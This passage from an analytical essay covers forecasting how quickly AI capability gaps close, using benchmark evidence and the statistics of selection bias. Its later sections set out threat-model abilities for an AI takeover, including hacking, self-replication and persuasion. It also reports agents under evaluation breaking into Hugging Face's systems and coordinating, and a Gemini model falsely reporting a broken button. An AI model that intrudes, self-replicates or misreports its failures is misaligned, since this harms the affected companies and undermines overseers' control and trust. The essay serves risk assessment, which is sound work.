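METR also checked whether progress was slower on some of its own tasks. It listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources, novelty or an environment that changes during the task, and counted how many applied to each task. Among tasks of similar length, AI systems' success rates were about eight percentage points lower for each additional feature. But success rates rose at a similar pace on tasks with more of these features and tasks with fewer, and METR saw no sign of a plateau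 on those with more.

This supports the constant-factor view, since messiness lowered performance without slowing improvement. But the messy tasks weren't very messy. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

Critics object that even the messiest of these tasks came with exact instructions and an automatic score. Whoever writes such a test has to know in advance what would count as a solution, and in a lot of difficult work, finding that out is much of the job. A head teacher who takes over a failing school has to decide what to fix first, and may not know for years whether it was the right choice. Progress on tasks with known solutions, which developers can train for, might be weak evidence of progress on other tasks, even when those with known solutions are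 long or untidy.

METR's collection had no tasks without a known solution, so it can't test the critics' point about such tasks. A defender of METR can reply that the trend was observed and doesn't depend on a theory of what makes tasks hard. If messiness slowed progress, the messier half of the tasks should have shown some sign of it. That is a reasonable argument for tasks with up to eight of the messiness features.

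In METR's test on its own software maintenance, contractors, who were less familiar with the code, took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than its usual maintainers, and AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon in contractor time would then be only about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. The sample was small, but people who work in one place for years are more like the maintainers, so horizons probably overstate how much of their work AI could take over.

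### Tasks outside the training

To tell the deep world from the contingent one more directly, Epoch AI suggested finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't be sure what is unusual, because companies don't publish their training data. But by August 2026 Epoch AI had two results that come close to such a test.

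The first test uses puzzles from an unnamed game, similar to chess puzzles. Companies are unlikely to have trained their models specifically on this game, but the models have improved at it anyway. The second test uses MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. AI systems do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, although they have much less code in the rare ones to learn from. MirrorCode is hard enough for this comparison to be informative, since the best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

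These results count against a strict version of the contingent view, in which every task needs its own training. At least some of the reasoning that models learn carries over to new games and unfamiliar programming languages. But both tasks have definite answers and resemble the puzzles and programming languages that companies do train on. It remains unclear whether reasoning also carries over to tasks that are harder to verify, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that AI is now getting better at everything at once.

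Progress sometimes does not carry over even between formats of the same task. In the search for hidden tokens, Haznitrama and colleagues showed the boxes as a picture, as text or as both. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one picture version and 0.99 when the same picture came with text, although the text added no information. The format did not significantly affect the scores of the 11 people who took the test. Someone who saw only the text results would have concluded that this gap was closed.

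The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap on pictures. The study is still useful as a warning about method, because its two versions differ far less from each other than a programming exam differs from running a department.

### Tasks taken from people's work

A benchmark's first results show how far earlier progress had already spread, because no developer has had time to work on the benchmark itself. This doesn't work for tests such as ARC-AGI, whose designers chose tasks that AI would fail. It works better for tests that take their tasks from real jobs.

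OpenAI published one of these, GDPval, in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, into tasks. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

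The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval appeared. It uses complete projects from freelance platforms, and people judge whether the AI's work is as good as the original freelancer's. The best system at launch matched the freelancer on 2.5% of the projects.

Both tests sample paid work, and their first results covered AI systems from the same period, but the scores were nearly 50% on GDPval and nearly zero on the freelance projects. GDPval tasks are well-described, one-off pieces of work that come with the necessary files, which is close to what developers train for. The freelance projects are longer and include work such as animation and architectural design, where the system has to use specialised software and check the images it produces.

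GDPval's first score is good evidence that progress had reached a wide range of office tasks before that benchmark existed. The Remote Labor Index shows that progress had not reached whole projects. A forecaster should treat this result as a late-2025 baseline, because AI systems have become much better at long tasks since then. Both benchmarks are now public and companies can work on them, so a later rise in scores is weaker evidence about untargeted abilities than the first score was.

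#### Code that passes and code that people accept

Automatic tests can also overstate success within a field that AI is good at. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A fix can pass the tests and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something that the tests don't cover.

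This measurement is useful because it holds the task constant and changes only the standard. It shows that the gap closed on test scores before it closed in actual use, but not that closing it in actual use will take long. The AI systems were from 2024 and 2025, and unlike a human contributor, they couldn't revise their work after the maintainers commented. If half of the repairs that pass the tests are acceptable in every generation of models, acceptable repairs will become more common at the same rate as passing ones.

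### From written answers to laboratory work

In virology, researchers measured AI's written knowledge first and its practical value later. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in the laboratory, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If written skill carried over to practice, a model like this would be expected to help a beginner greatly in the laboratory.

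Hong and colleagues tested something close to that in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled a procedure used in work on viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

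Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the result is much less precise than you would expect from the number of participants. By the usual approximation, the true effect of AI could be anything from lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would almost double it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

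The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners. If AI had enabled a third of them to finish the whole series, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect, because the series was so hard that hardly anyone finished it, with or without AI.

Written tests of a model also don't measure what a beginner can do with its help. A participant may not know what to ask, may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may have the right instructions but lack the manual skill to follow them. Better models could help with the first two problems by prompting the participant for details or checking photographs, and the models of autumn 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. Only a new trial can show how much of the difference between written scores and practical results remains.

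This case shows that an AI can score high on a written test and still provide little or no measurable benefit in practice. A single trial can't measure a trend, so it doesn't show that laboratory skills improve slowly.

### Measuring uneven profiles

These comparisons would be easier if researchers measured many different abilities on the same scale. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model on each task by how far it is above or below the human average, in standard deviations of human scores. The paper caps this score at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate.

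The set of these numbers is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every task has an index of zero.

The worked example uses two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average human contestant on the 2025 AIME, but 1.02 below the human average on the first version of ARC-AGI. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations respectively. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, so the newer model was less uneven by this measure.

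That example also shows how selection could mislead a careless user of the index. Developers had worked hard on both mathematics and ARC-AGI. If they keep closing the gaps that people test, the index will keep falling even if no untested ability improves. Morris and colleagues present the two tests only as an illustration, and a real profile would need tasks chosen for coverage, including some that are expensive to score.

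Whether the gap has closed also depends on the human baseline. Gemini 3 Pro's 75% on ARC-AGI is above the 64.2% average used for people, but clearly below the scores of the two people who solved nearly all the hidden puzzles.

Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the profile from benchmarks with the strengths and weaknesses that users notice. If users keep finding weaknesses that the benchmarks don't show, the benchmarks are probably missing some kinds of real work. Finding unmeasured gaps this way would take little effort, although users can also fail because they don't know how to ask for what they want.

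Another approach is to predict performance from what a task requires. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* describes ADeLe, a method that rates tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Researchers use a model's results on existing benchmarks to estimate the level it can handle on each dimension, then predict how it will do on tasks it has never attempted.

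Forecasters could apply this to the factory repair. They would rate how much attention, reasoning and familiarity it demands, record the model's predicted chance of success, and then test the prediction with a broken machine and a technician. If such predictions were accurate for many kinds of work that nobody had trained models to do, that would be strong evidence for the deep view. If they were accurate for exams but too high for repairs, forecasters could use the error to estimate how much to lower their expectations for untested abilities.

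## Correcting the estimate for selection

Until somebody runs such tests, a forecaster who wants a probability has to estimate it from the measured gaps and correct for selection. The arithmetic is easy, and survey statisticians worked out most of it long ago to deal with people who don't answer questionnaires. But every correction requires some fact about the unmeasured gaps. Nobody has a full list of capability gaps, so the gap counts and closing times in the examples are invented.

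### The rule of succession

Suppose that 20 gaps became famous, and that 18 of them closed within five years of somebody publishing a test. Suppose also that researchers followed all 20 for the full five years, so that none is censored. The obvious estimate for the next gap is 18/20, or 90%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a slightly lower figure. If r of m past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is

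(r + 1) ÷ (m + 2).

Here that is 19/22, or 86%. The rule works as if the forecaster had seen two extra gaps, one that closed and one that stayed open, so it never gives 0% or 100%.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, sets out what the rule assumes. Every gap has the same unknown chance p of closing in time. Given p, the gaps close independently. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The answer is then the average value of p after the evidence has come in:

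∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The equal starting weights don't matter much with 20 cases. A sceptic who started as if one of four earlier gaps had closed would get 19/24, or 79%.

A much bigger assumption is that the next gap is interchangeable with the earlier ones, so it doesn't matter which the forecaster saw first. Zabell gives the example of someone who records the colour of ravens to learn about ravens in general, but only sees the ones nearby. The 86% is a fair estimate for the next famous gap, but applying it to a gap nobody has tested requires a separate argument that the two are alike.

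The rule also gives little support to the claim that *all* the remaining gaps will close. If all m observed cases out of a total of N succeeded, the chance that all N succeed is (m + 1) ÷ (N + 1). So if all 20 famous gaps had closed in time and there were 200 gaps in total, the next one would have a 95% chance of closing in time (21/22), but the chance of all 200 doing so would be only 10% (21/201). According to Zabell, when the philosopher C. D. Broad published this result in 1918, people saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. Someone who thinks a single general ability might close every gap would reject the equal starting weights, put more weight on p = 1 and get a higher figure. That may be reasonable, but much of the confidence then comes from the theory rather than the 20 cases.

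### The size of the bias

In a hypothetical set of 100 gaps, 50 are easy to score and close in two years, and 50 are hard to score and close in eight. Builders measure 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy to score | Hard to score | Mean closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 50 | 50 | 5.0 years |
| Measured gaps | 40 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| Unmeasured gaps | 10 | 40 | 6.8 years |

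Someone who read only the record would expect an unmeasured gap to close in 3.2 years, but the right figure is more than twice that. In this example, measuring a gap doesn't affect how long it takes to close, so the whole error comes from selection.

The general formula takes two steps. Let s be the chance that somebody measures a gap, T its closing time and E the average over all gaps. A gap appears in the record in proportion to s, so the mean of the record is about E(sT) ÷ E(s). By the definition of covariance, E(sT) = E(s)E(T) + Cov(s,T). Dividing by E(s) and subtracting the true mean leaves

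observed mean − true mean = Cov(s,T) ÷ E(s).

In the example, E(sT) is 1.6 and E(s)E(T) is 2.5, so the covariance is −0.9. Dividing by 0.5 gives −1.8 years, which is the difference between 3.2 and 5.

Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, gives the same formula for surveys that people may decline to answer, and splits the covariance into its parts:

bias = correlation of s and T × standard deviation of s × standard deviation of T ÷ E(s).

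So there is no bias if builders are equally likely to measure every gap, or if their choices are unrelated to closing time. Otherwise, the bias has the same sign as the correlation. If builders preferred slow-closing gaps, the correlation would be positive and the record would make progress look too slow. Swapping the 80% and the 20% in the example gives a mean of 6.8 years for measured gaps and 3.2 years for unmeasured ones.

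Because the formula divides by E(s), the bias can be very large when builders measure only a small share of the gaps. At most, it is the standard deviation of T times √(1/E(s) − 1). *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) applies this limit to a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of the country's adults, chose to fill in. The bias could have reached 8.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for a random-sample survey with a 70% response rate.

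The ceiling is only an upper limit, but the 2006 Dutch election suggests that the problem is real. Three polls used web panels made up mostly of volunteers, and the pollsters weighted the answers to correct for that. Their forecasts missed by 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party on average, while a survey based on a random sample missed by 0.4. One of the web polls forecast 32 seats for the Socialist Party, which won 25.

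### Reweighting the measured gaps

A forecaster who knows s for each measured gap can remove the bias by counting that gap 1/s times. Each of the 40 easy gaps counts 1.25 times, so together they stand for 50. Each of the ten hard gaps counts five times, so they also stand for 50. The weighted mean is

(50 × 2 + 50 × 8) ÷ 100 = 5 years,

which is the true figure.

Reweighting works only if every gap had some chance of being measured. If there were 25 more gaps that nobody could build a test for, perhaps because the results take decades to appear, and each lasted 20 years, the true mean of all 125 gaps would be 8 years. Reweighting would still give 5, because none of the 25 was measured and so none can be given any weight.

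Bethlehem describes the same problem for people without internet access, who can't answer a web survey however long it runs. The bias is the missing share times the difference between the two groups' means, here 0.2 × (5 − 20) = −3 years. He points out that the bias may persist as more people get online, because those who remain offline may be increasingly unlike everyone else. Similarly, as test builders find ways to measure more AI abilities, the abilities still untested could become increasingly unlike the tested ones, even as their share shrinks.

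A very small chance of being measured causes a milder version of this problem. If builders measure one in a hundred gaps of some kind, that one gap has to represent all hundred, so anything unusual about it can shift the whole estimate.

Reweighting also assumes that, among gaps with the same recorded features, the measured ones close as fast as the others. Builders could easily break this assumption by picking the ten hard gaps on which they expect the earliest progress. If those ten close in 6 years and the other 40 take 8.5, hard gaps still average 8 years, but the reweighted mean falls to (50 × 2 + 50 × 6) ÷ 100 = 4 years. The true mean is 5 years, so reweighting removes part of the bias but leaves the estimate a year too low. Recording the builders' expectations, as well as how they scored the test, would allow a finer correction.

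In practice the forecaster doesn't know s either. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples (2018)* explains that nobody can estimate such chances from the selected sample alone, because it contains no information about the cases left out. The usual remedy is a second, random sample that records each case's features but needn't record the outcome. For capability gaps, researchers could draw tasks at random from people's jobs and note whether a program could score them, how long they take and whether a benchmark covers them. This would be fairly cheap because they wouldn't have to run AI on the tasks.

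The random sample then limits the precision of the whole estimate, no matter how many benchmarks are added. If 50 of 100 randomly drawn tasks are hard to score, the true share could be about ten percentage points higher or lower. The two kinds of gap differ by six years, so the uncertainty in the mean is about 0.6 years either way.

### When measuring a gap helps to close it

The discussion so far has assumed that an ability takes eight years to reach whether or not anyone tests it. If measuring a gap makes it close sooner, every closing time in the record already includes that effect. Reweighting the record would then estimate how long gaps would last if people started measuring all of them today, which will not happen.

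For an unmeasured gap, let W be the wait until somebody builds a test. As before, T₁ is the closing time with a test, now counted from the day the test appears, and T₀ is the closing time without one. Then

closing time = the smaller of T₀ and W + T₁.

Suppose, for example, that AI would learn to guide the factory repair in eight years without a test and in two years with one.

| Wait for a test | Gap closes after |
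|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 8 years, before the test appears |

If the three waits are equally likely, the average is 5.3 years. A forecaster who copied the two years from the record would be more than three years too early. One who corrected for selection, concluded that untested gaps of this kind last eight years, and stopped there would be almost three years too late. Stopping at that point is the main way a careful sceptic can overcorrect.

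The formula may still overestimate how long a gap takes to close, because it leaves out general progress during the wait for a test. If AI covers an eighth of the distance each year without a test, it will have covered three-eighths when a test arrives after three years. The remaining five-eighths then takes 1.25 years instead of the two that the formula allows for the whole distance, so the gap closes after 4.25 years instead of five.

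Two considerations instead suggest longer times. The record includes waits only for gaps that somebody eventually measured, so typical past waits are too short for gaps that builders have been avoiding. T₁ should also come from gaps that were about as hard to score. If a test of how well an AI system turns around a failing school took five years to produce each result, the gap wouldn't close within two years of the test's publication.

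How much this shortens a forecast depends on the difference between T₀ and T₁, and there is little good evidence on whether attention helps gaps close faster. If attention has no effect, T₁ equals T₀, the wait drops out of the formula, and only the correction for selection remains.

### Worst-case bounds

Reweighting and waiting times both require numbers that a forecaster may not have. The economist Charles Manski starts with what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing cases, and only then adds assumptions.

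Suppose there are 60 gaps. Builders measured 20 of them, and 90% of those have closed. That makes 18 closed gaps, two open ones and 40 about which nobody knows anything. If none of the 40 has closed, the overall share is 18/60, or 30%. If all of them have, it is 58/60, or 97%. In general, Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that the data alone restrict the share to the range

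from (measured share × closure rate) to (measured share × closure rate + unmeasured share).

The width of the range equals the unmeasured share, here 67 percentage points. Better results on the 20 measured gaps would move the range upwards without narrowing it. For the 40 unmeasured gaps alone, the range is 0% to 100%, and the forecaster can't narrow it from the record without making an assumption.

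The count of 60 gaps also depends on how finely the untested work is divided. If a finer division gave 600 gaps, with the same 20 measured, the range would run from 3% to nearly 100%. Weighting gaps by the hours people spend on the tasks would make the total less arbitrary, though hours are a poor guide to which abilities are dangerous.

Test results can also be wrong. If between half and all of the 18 gaps that closed by test score have also closed in actual use, the lower end of the estimate for actual use drops from 30% to 15%.

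Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, public-health researchers had the same kind of missing data. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois and 1.2% in Italy had been tested. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated that, without assumptions about untested people, the infection rate in each place could fall anywhere in a range more than 98 percentage points wide.

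They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the virus than tested people. This was easy to believe, because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. Together with an allowance for false negatives, the assumption narrowed the range for Italy's infection rate to between 0.3% and 51%. Even a range this wide can show that a naive estimate is wrong. Among Italy's confirmed cases 12.5% had died, but the range implied that at most 8.6% of all infected people had.

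### How many independent cases there are

The rule of succession treated the 20 famous gaps as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If they closed for shared reasons, they carry less information. When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, the effective number of cases is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.3, 20 benchmarks count as 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three, independent cases. Adding more benchmarks of the same sort hardly helps. Two hundred would count as 3.3 cases, and no number would count as more than 1/r, or 3.33.

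As a rough adjustment, the forecaster can put 2.7 closures out of three into the rule of succession, which gives 3.7/5, or 74% instead of 86%. The standard deviation for the underlying chance of closing also rises, from about 7 percentage points to about 18.

The value 0.3 is invented, and finding the real one would be difficult. This parameter describes whether gaps tend to close or stay open together. The correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks measure something else, so a forecaster can't use them instead.

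There are good reasons to expect r to be well above zero. Reasoning models improved at mathematics, programming and science questions at about the same time, so three closed gaps may reflect one advance. Also, a test is most useful if it separates the models now on sale, so many builders write questions of about the same difficulty, often in the same few formats. If they react to reasoning models by writing more reasoning tests, the whole collection tilts towards what those models do well. Averaging over more tests won't cancel a tilt that most of them share.

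The same clustering happens inside a benchmark. A model that learns one technique might solve 60 more of 300 problems because all 60 needed it. Its score would rise by 20 percentage points, but the next 20 could be much harder or much easier to gain. Benchmark points have no natural size, unlike years or kilograms, so recording the date on which a system passed a threshold fixed in advance is safer than extending the slope of a score curve.

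Treating the 20 closures as three cases keeps the forecaster from counting the same cause many times. It doesn't show whether the gaps closed together because of one general ability or because developers worked on all the famous tests at once.

Selection wastes data even when gaps close independently. *The Data Addition Dilemma (2024)* presents a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = correlation between getting measured and T × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × standard deviation of T,

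where f is the share of cases in the sample. In the earlier example, builders measured 50 of 100 gaps, the correlation was −0.6 and the standard deviation was 3 years, which gives the same error of −1.8 years. A random sample of only three gaps would typically miss the true mean by about 1.7 years. So 50 gaps that builders chose for convenience are worth about as much, for estimating the average, as three chosen by lottery.

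### Assumptions that narrow the range

Assuming more lets a researcher draw stronger conclusions but makes them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For the 60 gaps, different assumptions about the 40 unmeasured ones give very different answers.

| Assumption about the unmeasured gaps | Share of all 60 that have closed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
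| None | 30% to 97% | None needed |
| They close no more often than measured gaps | 30% to 90% | Records showing that builders mostly chose gaps on which they expected quick progress |
| They close at least as often as measured gaps | 90% to 97% | Spot checks in which AI already does most of the untested tasks |
| They close exactly as often | 90% | A lottery that decided which gaps to measure |

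The second and third rows differ only in the direction of the bias, yet their ranges hardly overlap. In the pandemic, the rules for getting a test determined that direction, but builders' habits don't, because some favour gaps that close fast and others favour gaps that close slowly. A forecaster who is unsure of the direction has to keep the range from the first row.

People who simply extend the record to other abilities are making the assumption in the last row, usually without saying so. Manski points out that data of this kind can't refute it. However many measured gaps close, and however fast, the unmeasured ones could be the same or entirely different.

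Splitting the gaps into groups allows a more modest assumption. Suppose that 16 of the 20 measured gaps were easy to score and four were hard, and that all the easy ones closed but only two of the hard ones did. Of the 40 unmeasured gaps, ten are easy and 30 are hard. It seems reasonable to assume that the ten easy ones have closed too, since they resemble the 16. For the 30 hard ones, the forecaster assumes only that they close no more often than the measured hard ones, so at most 15 have closed. The overall share is then between 28/60 and 43/60, or 47% to 72%. This range excludes 90%, the share of measured gaps that closed, and the forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how many of the hard gaps have closed to calculate it. However, the limit of 15 rests on only four cases.

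A limit on the share of gaps closed by one date can also limit the share closed by another. Manski and Molinari use this reasoning for viral infections, since anyone who has caught a virus by March has still caught it by April. If a thorough survey in 2028 found that at most 60% of a fixed list of gaps had closed, then no more than 60% could have closed by 2026. The argument works if "closed" means that some available AI system can do the task. It fails if "closed" means that a company's latest model can do it, because new models sometimes get worse at particular tasks, as Astra did at banking support.

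Manski and Molinari object to giving a single figure when the assumptions behind it are poorly justified. Someone who needs one number to make a decision can still choose it from the range of 30% to 97%, provided they are clear about where it came from. A forecaster who guesses that half of the unmeasured gaps have closed gets 38/60, or 63%, for the whole list. The 18 known closures account for 30 percentage points of that, and the guess accounts for the other 33. For a single unmeasured gap, the 50% estimate is based entirely on the guess.

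*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (Manski) observes that more data can ease the conflict between strength and credibility, but it matters how the data are collected. If builders measured ten more gaps of their own choosing, half of the gaps would remain unmeasured, and the range would still be 50 points wide. If researchers instead drew ten of the 40 unmeasured gaps by lottery, paid for expensive human judging where necessary, and found that AI had closed four, a standard 95% interval for the 40 would run from about 12% to 74%. The share for all 60 would then be between roughly 38% and 79%. Ten tests can't give a precise answer, but these would provide the first direct evidence about the unmeasured gaps.

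## Choosing a reference class for abilities a takeover would need

Correcting for selection improves the estimate of the average unmeasured gap, but a takeover would depend instead on a few particular abilities, and AI systems might need all of them at once. Some of these abilities, such as breaking into computers, resemble tasks on existing benchmarks, while others, such as running a chip factory, resemble almost nothing that anyone has tested.

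### The abilities and their tests

Scenarios in which AI systems seize control from humans vary a good deal, but they tend to draw on the same six abilities.

| Ability | Why a takeover might need it | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects with sparse feedback | A plan may take months and give few signs of whether it is working | Mostly software tasks with automatic scores |
| Cyber operations | To escape a company's control or enter other systems | Many, including hacking tasks of increasing length |
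| AI research | To improve the AI systems themselves | Research-engineering tasks of up to about a day |
| Persuasion | To get help and prevent resistance | Some, including tests of political persuasion |
| Acquiring resources | To pay for computers and helpers | Simplified versions of parts of the job |
| Physical production | To keep power and computers running without humans | Hardly any |

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models for several of these abilities. Its first public overview covers two years of testing in areas including cyber security, autonomous behaviour and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

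The clearest trend is in cyber operations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models in 2023 that could manage apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025, models started completing tasks that typically need ten years or more. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

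AISI says it is unclear whether those two models belong to a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's set of cyber tasks is narrow and that both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest ones, so the set is close to saturated.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent models continue long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. It cites security researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so, which turned out to be roughly right. But SWE-bench Verified measures programming. AISI's results are more direct evidence about hacking, and they did break the earlier trend.

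AISI also tests whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, which would make them harder to shut down. It released a benchmark for this, RepliBench, in April 2025. The necessary skills have been improving, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* lists self-replication among the areas AISI found particularly concerning. But the tests in the trends report use simplified versions of the task. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had seen no evidence of harmful or spontaneous self-replication.

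That was in December 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators found that many of the agents had coordinated with each other. This ability to coordinate came to light through a real attack, and a forecaster who relied on the scores of single models would not have had it on the list.

Evidence on acquiring resources is mostly anecdotal. Toner describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models competed to sell merchandise. They sold some, which would have been hard to imagine a year or two earlier. But Google's Gemini reported that the publish button in its shop was broken, when the problem was that Gemini couldn't click properly.

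The ability to carry out long projects with sparse feedback may be the hardest of the six to test. To train an AI system to run a start-up, a developer might have to let it run one for several years. Even then, nobody could be sure which of its decisions had mattered and how much was luck. But human chief executives bring skills from other work rather than learning by running a million companies. An AI system might do the same, in which case its progress on shorter tasks would be stronger evidence about its ability to handle long projects.

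### The reference class problem

To give a probability for an ability that has no test, forecasters usually look for similar past cases. But every case belongs to many classes. A pothole in a steep back lane beside a school could be grouped with potholes in back lanes, on hills or near schools, and the average repair time may be different for each group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes the reference class problem.

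Choosing the narrowest class seems sensible only if it contains cases other than the gap in question. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem of choosing a class remains even if a probability is just a degree of confidence, since the forecaster still has to decide which facts to base that confidence on.

At least five classes could serve for takeover-relevant abilities:

| Reference class | What it suggests | Main weakness |
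|---|---|---|
| Famous benchmarks that closed | Gaps close within a few years | Includes no gap that stayed open |
| All benchmarks | Closure is less certain and often slower | Many have little follow-up, and all were possible to score |
| Verifiable tasks | Time horizons double every few months | Most of the six abilities are only partly verifiable |
| Slow-feedback fields, such as driving and robotics | Progress takes many years | Few cases and poor data |
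| Dangerous-capability tests | Cyber tasks lengthen quickly | Little evidence outside hacking |

We can't estimate the probability that a capability gap will close from the famous closed benchmarks. They were included in the reference class because they closed, so the closure rate among them is 100% whatever the true probability is.

Dangerous-capability tests are an obvious candidate for the reference class. AISI picks its tests because the abilities matter for safety, so they are less exposed to companies' marketing than the scores in launch announcements. But these abilities are grouped together because people worry about them, and they aren't necessarily equally difficult. For example, hackers usually find out whether an attack has worked much sooner than people building a power station find out whether it works. Fast progress at hacking is therefore weak evidence of fast progress at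 building power stations, even if a takeover needs both.

It is better to choose a reference class for each ability separately, using features that plausibly affect how fast AI improves at it: how long an attempt takes, whether a program can check the result, whether an opponent fights back and whether the work is physical. On this basis, much of hacking and the programming side of AI research belong with verifiable tasks, while physical production is closer to driving. Persuasion is harder to classify, because a system can quickly practise changing someone's mind in one conversation but not keeping a government's trust for five years.

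#### One case worked through

Suppose that AI systems can complete 8-hour tasks in some field half the time, and that a takeover would need 1,000-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work. The number of doublings required is

log₂(1,000 ÷ 8) = 6.97, or about seven.

The choice of class then decides how long a doubling takes.

| Where the forecaster gets the rate | Doubling time | Time to 1,000-hour tasks |
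|---|---|---|
| A typical rate for verifiable tasks | 4 months | 28 months |
| AISI's cyber estimate, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 33 months |
| AISI's cyber estimate, November 2025 | 8 months | 4.6 years |
| METR's estimate for driving | 20 months | 11.6 years |

The two cyber estimates come from the same institute, three months apart, and still differ by almost two years. Errors about the starting point change the forecast less. If systems could really manage only 4-hour tasks, the forecast would move by one doubling time.

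The standard of reliability matters more. A system that succeeds half the time may be useful to a programmer who can check its work, but a covert plan that fails half the time would probably get noticed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) cites METR's finding that requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the time horizon about five times shorter. Making up that difference takes 2.3 more doublings, which would add nine months at the fast rate or almost four years at the slow one.

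If 28 months and 11.6 years seem equally plausible, a forecaster can say that the ability has about an even chance of arriving within three years and will otherwise probably take more than ten. This is more informative than averaging the two to get seven years, which neither reference class supports.

### Adding up the named gaps

Another approach is to list everything that separates today's systems from the ability in question and estimate each item. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in April 2025 for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding that an AI company's best engineer does, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Many takeover scenarios include something like it because it would speed up AI research.

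They started from the saturation of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks on which people had up to eight hours. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each remaining gap. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
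| Longer tasks, of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback from others | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gaps nobody had thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to 42.5, 32.6 and 74.6 months. These totals are only a rough guide to the forecasts, partly because the model assumes AI will speed up its own development along the way. The model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

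Unlike a single reference class, such a list lets readers see where the forecasters disagree and replace any number they find implausible. Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, identifies feedback as the biggest point of disagreement. If a software project takes people six months, he finds it hard to imagine developers needing much less time than that to build an AI system that can do it, because producing training examples or checking the results may take them just as long.

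Most of the numbers are still guesses, as the forecasters acknowledge. For the feedback gap, Lifland estimated three ranges by intuition and had OpenAI's o3-mini multiply them. The result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed about right to him. Existing benchmarks could not have been used to check the estimates, because the forecasters expected all the relevant ones to be saturated by then.

#### The allowance for unknown gaps

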